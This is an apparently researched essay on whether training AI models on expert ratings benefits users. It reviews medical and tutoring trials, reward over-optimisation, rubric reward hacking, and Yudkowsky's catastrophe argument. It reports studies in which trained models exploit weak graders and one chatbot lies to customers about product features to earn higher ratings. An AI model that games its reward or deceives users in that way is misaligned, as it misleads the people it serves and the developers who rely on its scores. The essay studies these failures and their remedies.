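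The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the officers with the tool and those without it were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of the patients in the analysis saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. As an invented example, suppose one clinic treats sicker people, and treatment fails for 4% of its patients without the tool and 3% with it. At a second clinic, the rates are 1.3% without the tool and 1% with it. If officers with the tool see three-quarters of their patients at the first clinic, and the other officers see only a quarter of theirs there, the overall failure rates are 2.0% without the tool and 2.5% with it. The tool would look harmful overall despite helping at both clinics.

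The adjusted estimate corresponds to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Treatment failed in only about 20 of every 1,000 patients, so 13 fewer would be a very large benefit, while 1 more would be a small harm. The claim in the paper's summary that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" is stronger than the data justify, because a moderate benefit is still entirely possible, though a dramatic one is unlikely. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take well over 30,000 patients, by a standard calculation with similar assumptions.

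(For a clinic manager, this may be enough. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and the physicians who reviewed adverse events found no sign that it caused harm. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, 5 fewer failures per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer failures.)

The trial also suggests how expert ratings could rise without patients doing better. Officers could copy AI Consult's text into the notes that the physicians rated. Suppose that treatment fails for 1% of patients with good notes and 3% of those with poor ones, and that the tool raises the share of good notes from 50% to 70%. If the better notes reflect better care, failures should fall by 0.4 percentage points. If half of the improvement is only in the writing, they should fall by 0.2 points. The ratings would then violate Prentice's criterion, because a good note written with the tool would be a weaker sign of good care than one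 written without it.

Some of the improvement was probably in the care itself, since Agweyu and colleagues found slightly lower spending on antibiotics in the AI group. But they found no clear difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly for feverish patients or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

Good advice can help only if people follow it. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in 20% of these cases, partly followed it in 57%, and ignored it in 23%. The physicians thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in 28% of cases. If the physicians were right, much of the advice they approved of had less chance to help because officers did not fully follow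 it.

Even the main outcome partly depended on expert judgement, because physicians decided what counted as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Death and hospital admission are more objective, but only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted, too few to compare. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare events might need a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

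Both studies test whether care that experts rate more highly leaves patients better off. They don't test whether training on expert ratings helps, because Penda used GPT-4o as OpenAI supplied it, with written instructions and examples. OpenAI trains its models on human feedback of several kinds, but neither study compared GPT-4o with a version that lacked it. (OpenAI also funded the first study and took part in its analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the second.)

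### Good medical answers in the hands of the public

Unlike clinical officers, who have medical training, most people who ask a chatbot about a headache can't tell which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied how 1,298 people in the United Kingdom made medical decisions with and without an assigned chatbot. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants imagined being the patient, decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

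The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people using AI.

Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find out why medical knowledge from the models didn't reach users. Some of it was lost because the models didn't get the information they needed or misread it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, and in 16 of the 30 that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. The rest was lost after the models made their suggestions. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Two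 people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A doctor who rated the models' answers to the complete scenarios would have had good reason to approve of most of them, but she would not have seen what happened when a user wrote only "my head really hurts". Ratings can be accurate for the answers raters see and still be a poor guide to benefit, because users ask different questions from those in the test. Developers can reduce this problem by having doctors rate whole conversations with real users, including whether the model asked about symptoms the user hadn't mentioned. OpenAI's HealthBench already uses conversations, but it doesn't record what patients did next.

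Substitutes for real users also predicted poorly how well people did with a model's help. When Bean and colleagues had another AI play the patient, these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. How well simulated patients did on a scenario was also a poor guide to how well people did on it. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help.

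Whether people can name their condition is only a proxy for whether they get well. Someone who goes to hospital without knowing the words "subarachnoid haemorrhage" can still get the right treatment, so it matters more whether people chose the right course of action. They did so only about 43% of the time, with or without AI. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these models didn't help, and much weaker evidence that they did harm. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out more.

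Although the paper appeared in 2026, the experiment ran from August to October 2024, with models that developers have since surpassed. More medical knowledge could not have closed much of the gap in naming conditions, because the models already had nearly all the knowledge the task required. But a model that asks about missing symptoms and ends with one clear recommendation might close much of it. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with current models before applying its figures to them.

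The experiment tests whether good answers, as judged by the doctors' answer key, benefit users. It cannot show the effect of training on expert ratings in particular, because the three developers trained their models in different ways and Bean and colleagues did not compare versions trained with and without such ratings.

### Handing over answers

Researchers can measure benefit sooner in tutoring than in medicine, because a student can take an exam an hour after the lesson. Tutoring also provides some of the best evidence that educators know something about what helps students that the students' immediate success doesn't show.

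Teachers generally disapprove of tutors who give answers away, and a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025 suggests they are right. Secondary-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that followed teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, and the students who had used it did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

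A developer who rewarded success in practice would have concluded that both chatbots were teaching well, although one did harm and the other made little difference. The teachers' standard correctly identified the better chatbot, but that chatbot helped less than the practice scores suggested, since students who got its hints learned no more than those who had no AI. The researchers put the teachers' guidance into the chatbot's instructions and did not train it on ratings.

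*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review by Stanford University's SCALE education research initiative, similarly concludes that tools guiding students step by step show more promise than general-purpose chatbots. It also warns that research on how AI affects school students is still extremely limited.

### Do the tutors that experts prefer teach more?

Choosing among tutors that all try to teach is a harder test for experts. For *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) collected both expert preferences and learning gains for the same AI tutors. They prepared 2,383 people for the GRE, an entrance exam for US graduate schools. Each person took a 27-question test, spent an hour working with an AI tutor, working with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test with different questions.

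Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and a half and two more correct answers. Averaged across all the AI tutors, students' gains were statistically equivalent to those of students with human tutors. No group practised alone, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the tutor and how much from an hour of practice.

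Separately, 51 experienced GRE tutors compared pairs of AI-written lesson plans and practice problems without knowing which AI had written them. Their 2,028 reviews showed clear differences between most of the AI tutors, but a statistical test detected no differences in learning gains among the 12 that taught both halves of the exam. Average gains for those 12 ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points. The experts particularly liked the plans by Anthropic's Opus models, but the three versions of Opus ranked first, sixth and tenth for learning gains, and the one in tenth was Opus 5, apparently the experts' favourite.

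Northcutt and colleagues do not report a correlation between the experts' scores and the learning gains, but they publish detailed figures for another measure of teaching quality, which works like a simple rubric. They used research on good teaching to derive six rules that a computer could check in each conversation, such as whether the tutor asked the student to explain their reasoning or to attempt a problem early on. The table gives each tutor's average score on the six rules, calculated from the published percentages, alongside its students' average gain.

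| Tutor | Score on six teaching rules (%) | Learning gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89 | 12.6 |
| Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 87 | 16.0 |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 86 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66 | 14.3 |
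| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66 | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61 | 14.9 |

The rank correlation between the two columns for the 12 AI tutors is −0.01, which is as close to no relationship as one could expect to see. The human tutors scored lowest on the rules, but only three of the AI tutors had higher gains. (The comparison with humans is a little unfair, because they taught by video call and the rules may suit typed conversation better.)

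The gains in the table are too imprecise to show that good teaching practice makes no difference. Their standard deviation is about 1.3 points, and sampling error alone would produce about 1.2. By the earlier reasoning on reliability, less than a fifth of the variance reflects real differences between the tutors. Even a perfect ranking of the tutors by teaching quality would correlate with the measured gains at only about 0.4, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 12 tutors.

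The study suggests that what the experts preferred can make only a small difference to learning over an hour. The best and worst AI tutors differed by 3.9 points, or about one question in 27, and much of that difference is probably chance. The experts saw clear differences in quality between plans that seem to have led to similar amounts of learning. Small differences in learning might add up over a whole term, but Northcutt and colleagues did not follow the students beyond the second test.

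Students could click a button to dispute the AI's marking of an answer, and they did so less often with tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred. In the mathematics half, the experts' ratings of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with students' disputes (counting fewer disputes as better). A dispute doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, but this is fairly good evidence that the experts could detect errors. The experts may have recognized real strengths that made little difference to what students learned.

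One reason may be that the experts judged lesson plans, while students spent their hour in conversation. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed also matters. In mathematics sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those students gained more. An expert who reads a finished plan can't tell how long a student will wait for each reply. But speed is not a complete explanation, because GPT-5.5 Pro took 31 seconds per reply and had the second-highest gain in the table.

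The team also tried giving the AI tutors more detailed teaching instructions, such as letting students attempt a problem before offering hints. In an early pilot, mathematics students gained 8.9 points with the detailed instructions and 14.3 with minimal ones. In a later comparison using two other AI models, students gained about 4 points more with the detailed instructions. None of these differences was statistically reliable, and the groups in the later comparison took part at different times. It remains unclear whether an AI teaches better when it follows standard teaching advice.

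*StudentBench* directly tests the link between excellence and benefit, but only for lesson plans. It used commercial and open models as released, without training them on the experts' preferences. Expert ratings that the developers bought may have influenced those models, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

### LearnLM in schools

Google's LearnLM is the only AI in these studies whose developers have described training it on human ratings of tutoring. Those ratings measured how closely it followed a teacher's instructions, and Google separately used educators' comparisons to judge its tutors. A trial with LearnLM therefore comes closer than the others to testing whether training on human ratings benefits users.

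In 2025 Google and Eedi, a company that runs an online mathematics platform, reported such a trial with 165 students at five secondary schools in the United Kingdom. Some students chatted with a human tutor. Others received messages that LearnLM drafted and, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, a human tutor reviewed. The supervising tutors could rewrite a draft until they were happy to send it themselves, but they sent 76.4% of the drafts with at most one or two characters changed. Students who worked with LearnLM solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students who had a human tutor alone.

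This result is encouraging because it shows that an AI trained partly on ratings of its teaching can support learning about as well as skilled tutors do. The 5.5-point advantage is less certain because the trial was small and exploratory. If it is real, expert approval can't explain it, since an expert had approved every message that students in either group received. LearnLM's messages may have been more patient or thorough in ways that tutors value in other people's messages but not when writing their own.

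The human review also limits what we can conclude about LearnLM by itself, because the supervisors edited or replaced nearly a quarter of its drafts. Those drafts may have been the ones that would have confused students most.

An AI tutor also can't help students who don't use it. According to the National Student Support Accelerator, a tutoring research programme at Stanford, students spent an average of only two to five minutes a week on one AI tutoring program. Human encouragement got them to use it more, but not enough to improve their results. Educators could give every reply from such a tutor full marks, and students would still learn almost nothing from it. The Accelerator reports that the strongest results so far come from AI that advises human tutors during lessons.

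None of these trials compared the same AI with and without training on expert ratings. To find out whether the ratings help, a developer would have to randomly assign users to two versions of a model that differed only in that training and measure which group ended up better off. Companies already compare versions of their chatbots on different groups of users, usually to see which version people like or use more.

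Measuring learning would not be very expensive, at least in tutoring. The spread of scores in *StudentBench* implies that a trial with about 2,100 students would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points in learning between two versions of a tutor. At the $50 a session that Northcutt and colleagues paid, the students would cost about $105,000. This trial would measure only what students learned in an hour, and following them for a year would cost more. But $105,000 is very little compared with the billions of dollars that AI companies have spent on professionals' judgements.

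## What happens when a model is optimised for expert approval

Experts rate existing answers, but training then changes the answers, because the policy learns to write whatever earns the highest reward. Ratings that tracked benefit on the old answers may stop tracking it on the new ones. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and it is the main threat to the robustness premise.

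### Picking the best of 100 answers

Suppose that an expert's rating of an answer is the sum of its benefit to the user and the impression it makes for other reasons, such as polish or a confident tone:

rating = benefit + impression

Suppose also that benefit and impression are independent and normally distributed, with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. Their variances, 1 and 4, add up to 5, so ratings have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24.

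A model now writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the one with the best rating, a method known as *best-of-n sampling*. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the rating rises by 2.51 × 2.24, or about 5.6. Benefit supplies a fifth of the variance in ratings, and therefore a fifth of the gain:

gain in benefit = 5.6 × 1 / (1 + 4) ≈ 1.1

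The other 4.5 is impression. A developer who treated the rating as a measure of benefit would overstate the improvement fivefold, but users would still be better off, and choosing from more answers would help them further. With 10,000 answers, the rating rises by 8.6 and benefit by 1.7. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove the general formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). It implies that if independent noise of this kind were the only problem, a higher rating would always mean some real gain.

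Using specialists who are less easily impressed would also help. If the standard deviation of impression fell from 2 to 1, the highest-rated of 100 answers would bring a benefit of 1.8 instead of 1.1.

### How benefit can fall

Users benefit less when a policy can impress experts in ways that make its answers less helpful. Suppose doctors like to see warnings in medical advice. The first two warnings help the patient, but any more make the important ones harder to find. In this invented example, an answer with n warnings has a benefit to the patient of n − n²/4, and its impression on doctors is n.

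| Warnings | Benefit | Impression | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | −1.25 | 5 | 3.75 |

If the answers that doctors rated had at most two warnings, the ratings rank them exactly by how much they help the patient. But a policy that maximises the rating will give four warnings, which help the patient no more than none. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this, because doctors really do rate answers with four warnings highest.

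Benefit can also fall if impressions have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In the earlier example of 100 answers, one answer in 1,000 might contain a trick, such as a convincing but made-up citation, that adds 20 to the impression and nothing to the benefit. The most impressive of 100 answers would then bring an average benefit of about 1.0. The most impressive of 1,000 would bring only about 0.6, because 63% of batches of 1,000 contain at least one answer with the trick, and such an answer is almost always chosen.

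A policy can also learn to write answers unlike any that the experts saw. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep adding text long after it stops being useful. A doctor would mark these answers down, but the reward model doesn't because its training data included no answers like them with low ratings.

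### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have been too expensive. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised a policy against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

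Simple formulas fitted the large model's score. If d is the square root of the KL term, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, then the score is

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly over-optimisation drags it down. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole improvement has gone. The team fitted this formula to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with 60,000.

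Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. The KL penalty, which is usually used to restrain training, did not reduce it and had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this depends on the settings. They used models from the GPT-3 family, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The experiment measured only the gap between a reward model and the ratings it had learned from. Any gap between the ratings and what people really want would add to this one, and Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

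More recent work asks how much extra ratings help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is how far the policy may move, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit. The logarithm grows very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

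Their experiments fit this well. Another large reward model stood in for the raters. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable quality grew roughly with the square root of log M, though log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models. Making a policy safe to optimise harder therefore takes many more ratings of the same kind.

### A grader that gives undeserved credit

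When an AI marks answers against a rubric, the model being trained can learn to exploit the marker, raising its reward without achieving what the reward stands for. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied this problem, called *reward hacking*, at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own machine-written rubric. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A reference panel of three much stronger models from different companies took no part in the training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of both.

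Every 25 training steps, the team measured the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, and the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

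Scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

Across all the runs, the team classified 53,447 undeserved credits. In 36% of them, the grader gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as when an answer recommended a test without explaining why and the criterion asked for both. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one but in almost the same proportions, so a better grader seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

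### A rubric that leaves things out

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a good grader is enough. They had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with those from the original model. The panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they were not.

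When judged without the rubrics on scales from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its overall quality was about a point lower. The original model also did better in the other three runs. The closest result was in science with the strong grader, where the trained model won 37.6% of the comparisons.

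The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9% to things it should avoid, such as errors. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way one can be wrong, rambling or overconfident. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Its answers grew longer and made more claims, more of them false. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. They did not rebalance the rubrics to see whether the decline would stop.

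Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but as with the machine-written rubrics, most of the weight (76%) goes to things an answer should contain. The panel again favoured the trained model when judging with those criteria and the original model when judging without them.

### Errors of the grader, the rubric and the expert

The sodium bicarbonate rubric described earlier gives 4 points for explaining why only a partial correction is wise. If an AI grader gives those points to an answer that merely mentions partial correction, the grader has made an error. If an answer hides the dose in two pages of background and loses no points, the rubric has a gap. If the dose the expert considers safe is too high, even a perfect grader with a complete rubric would train the policy to recommend that dose.

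Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment separates the first two but can't detect the third, because AI models did all the judging. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which is reassuring about individual criteria but less so about overall quality. No patients took part, and the concise answers the panel preferred may not be what patients need.

Getting AI judges to agree with one another doesn't necessarily bring them closer to human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), five AI judges scored answers against rubrics, and an AI editor rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another more (Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.069), but no more with the human experts. On HealthBench, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. If a developer clarifies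 a rubric until its AI graders agree, they may only be making the same mistakes.

### Rubric Dropout

A rubric normally stays the same throughout training, so a shortcut that satisfies one of its criteria gets the same reward every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so no shortcut is reliably rewarded. It scores all answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, which keeps their scores comparable.

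The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check the results on medical and science benchmarks outside the training data. The table shows the percentage scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the largest Qwen3 model.

| Criteria removed | Medical, best score | Medical, average late in training | Science, best score | Science, average late in training |
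|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout, which removes some of the criteria, slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. In medicine, removing 60% was slightly harmful on balance. Late in training without dropout, every science answer ran to the maximum length and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

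Dropout works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the scores further.

The best scores were almost the same with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would do almost as well without it. That moment is hard to find because the training grader's score never shows it, and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal by comparing how a policy writes with and without the rubric in view. In all their runs, the two styles were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

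Dropout can't add criteria that are missing from the rubrics. The stronger judge in this experiment also used rubrics, so its scores don't measure whether the answers were better in ways that rubrics don't cover.

### Judging after the consequences

Experts can also misjudge an answer because they rate it before the user has acted on it. They have to predict what the user will do with it, and the answer itself can influence that prediction. If a shopping assistant falsely says a television is excellent, for example, buying it looks wise at the time of rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose having another AI simulate what the user does next and how it turns out, and showing raters the result before they judge the conversation. They use a simulation because waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes dangerous.

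Their theorem concerns a rater who sees the first N steps of what follows and is more likely to choose the better of two outcomes the larger the difference between them. As N grows, the rater's choices come as close as you like to those of someone who could see the entire future. The remaining error is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ, a number below 1, is how much each step counts compared with the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

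The theorem assumes that the rater sees what would really happen, so it gives no guarantee when the simulator is inaccurate. For that case, Liang and colleagues argue separately that the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying about the product, because the simulator never reads its sales talk. This is a good argument against one kind of deception, but the customer's decision still depends on what the chatbot says. If the simulator wrongly assumes that everyone enjoys an expensive television, the chatbot can earn higher ratings by steering people towards expensive ones.

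In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers on three products whose features only it could see. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1, and one who bought a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on the price. An AI judge provided the feedback. After training on immediate feedback, one model (Llama 2 7B) earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score was −0.71. It had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. After training on hindsight feedback, its rating was 0.41 and its customers' average score was +0.18. Experiments on restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

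Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use versions of another model, Llama 3 8B.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

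People's immediate ratings of the two versions were almost equal, so a developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the version that served people far better. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter, but weaker evidence about expert ratings, because the raters in training were simulated customers. A real expert who could see the products' features would have caught the false claim about 8K without hindsight.

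The method also depends on how accurate the simulator is. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own much smaller model reduced the value to customers from 0.18 to 0.12, which is still far better than −0.71. But this simulator mostly had to work out whether a product had a certain feature. Predicting whether a pupil will remember a method next month, or how a widower will feel in a year, is much harder. In the British study of medical chatbots, simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than real people did. Training a medical chatbot with a simulator that overestimated patients this much would reward it as if its answers were already good enough.

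### Fresh ratings and real outcomes

Developers can also pause training to have experts rate the policy's current answers, then train a new reward model on those ratings before continuing. This corrects the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar answers, since a doctor who sees a 3,000-word reply to a simple question will mark it down. Experts can also add missing criteria to a rubric once they see how the policy exploits the gap.

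Gao and colleagues estimate the gain from their curves. If the policy moves the same total distance d but the developer refreshes the ratings over k rounds, final quality rises by

β × d × log k.

Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. They derived this from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it. They also note that refreshing doesn't remove the part of a rating that was noise or impression from the start. In the example of the 100 answers, the fresh answers would impress experts as easily as the old ones, and in the example of the warnings, experts would keep asking for four.

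The main cost is the experts' time. If a round needs 40,000 comparisons, about as many as Nvidia collected, and three specialists each spend ten minutes on every comparison, the round would cost $8 million at the $400 an hour that recruiters were offering lawyers. Smaller rounds would be cheaper but would give the new reward model less to learn from.

Training on real outcomes could in principle correct the experts' own errors as well. Patients who received two warnings would do better than those who received four, and the reward would reflect this whatever doctors thought. Outcomes are noisy because recovery depends mostly on things other than the answer. But this luck averages out across users, and a policy can't learn to produce it the way it can learn to make a good impression. If luck has a standard deviation of 5 and impression has one of 2, the average outcome for seven users measures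 an answer's benefit slightly more precisely than one expert's rating.

Training a model on user outcomes is slow and expensive, because developers have to follow people up, and it harms those who receive bad answers in the meantime. Developers also tend to measure whichever outcomes are convenient. A tutoring model rewarded for next week's test scores, for example, may drill pupils for the test. For some tasks, such as writing a eulogy, it is hard to say what outcome to measure.

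Where a relevant outcome is quick and easy to check, developers can combine it with expert judgement. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a team at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric. Before using the rubric, they checked its scores against expert verdicts they had set aside. The reward combined the rubric score with a direct measure of whether the search had found passages containing the answer, which a model can't raise merely by sounding expert. The model's searches improved modestly, by up to 6% over versions trained on simpler rewards.

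Hindsight simulation is faster and safer than waiting for real outcomes and, unlike collecting fresh ratings, it helps raters who can't foresee what an answer will lead to. But the developer has to trust the simulator, and checking it requires some real outcomes.

### The argument from systematic errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that maximising human ratings is dangerous in principle. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from very capable AI, describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". Random errors would mostly cancel out in a large dataset, but whatever predicts the ratings best will also predict the regular errors. An AI that perfectly maximised the ratings would therefore seek out the cases that raters wrongly score highly. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently powerful AI of this kind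 would kill the people who gave the ratings.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue about this argument, Eli asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. The other participant agrees that slight errors would be fine if they were slight everywhere, but argues that the danger comes from situations where ratings are wildly wrong, because a strong optimiser ends up there. Eli objects that modest errors matter too. As a young man, he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he switched to easier books as a result.

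Eli also suggests that an AI given enough examples, such as a trillion descriptions of happy lives, might learn what people value so precisely that its remaining errors would concern things nobody minds. His partner accepts that the AI would probably form such a concept but doubts that it would pursue it, because pursuing high ratings earns more reward wherever ratings and happiness differ in training. Eli then proposes that an AI may learn simple rules early on, such as not hurting people, and keep them. But he acknowledges that the AI might avoid everything it had been punished for and choose the next most harmful thing.

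Yudkowsky's claim in the dialogue is about what happens if a very powerful AI maximises human ratings. The dialogue also treats whether training on ratings produces such an AI as a separate question, and someone could accept his claim and still answer no.

For chatbots trained on expert ratings, the early steps of the argument are well supported. Experts have consistent habits of judgement, such as the psychiatrist who wanted a disclaimer in nearly every answer, and the rubric experiments show policies shifting towards whatever a grader wrongly rewards. Hiring experts removes many factual errors but may add habits that a whole profession shares. The claim that this leads to catastrophe has much less support. In these experiments the answers became longer, less accurate and somewhat worse, and the developers could have stopped at any time. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too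 weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that could.

Yudkowsky says that none of the AI alignment problems he lists would be impossible to solve with a century of work and unlimited retries. He worries that we must succeed on the first attempt that matters. Chatbot developers can retry, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update within days. But they retry only when they notice a problem, and expert ratings stay high when the experts share the model's error, so someone has to check what happened to users to discover it.
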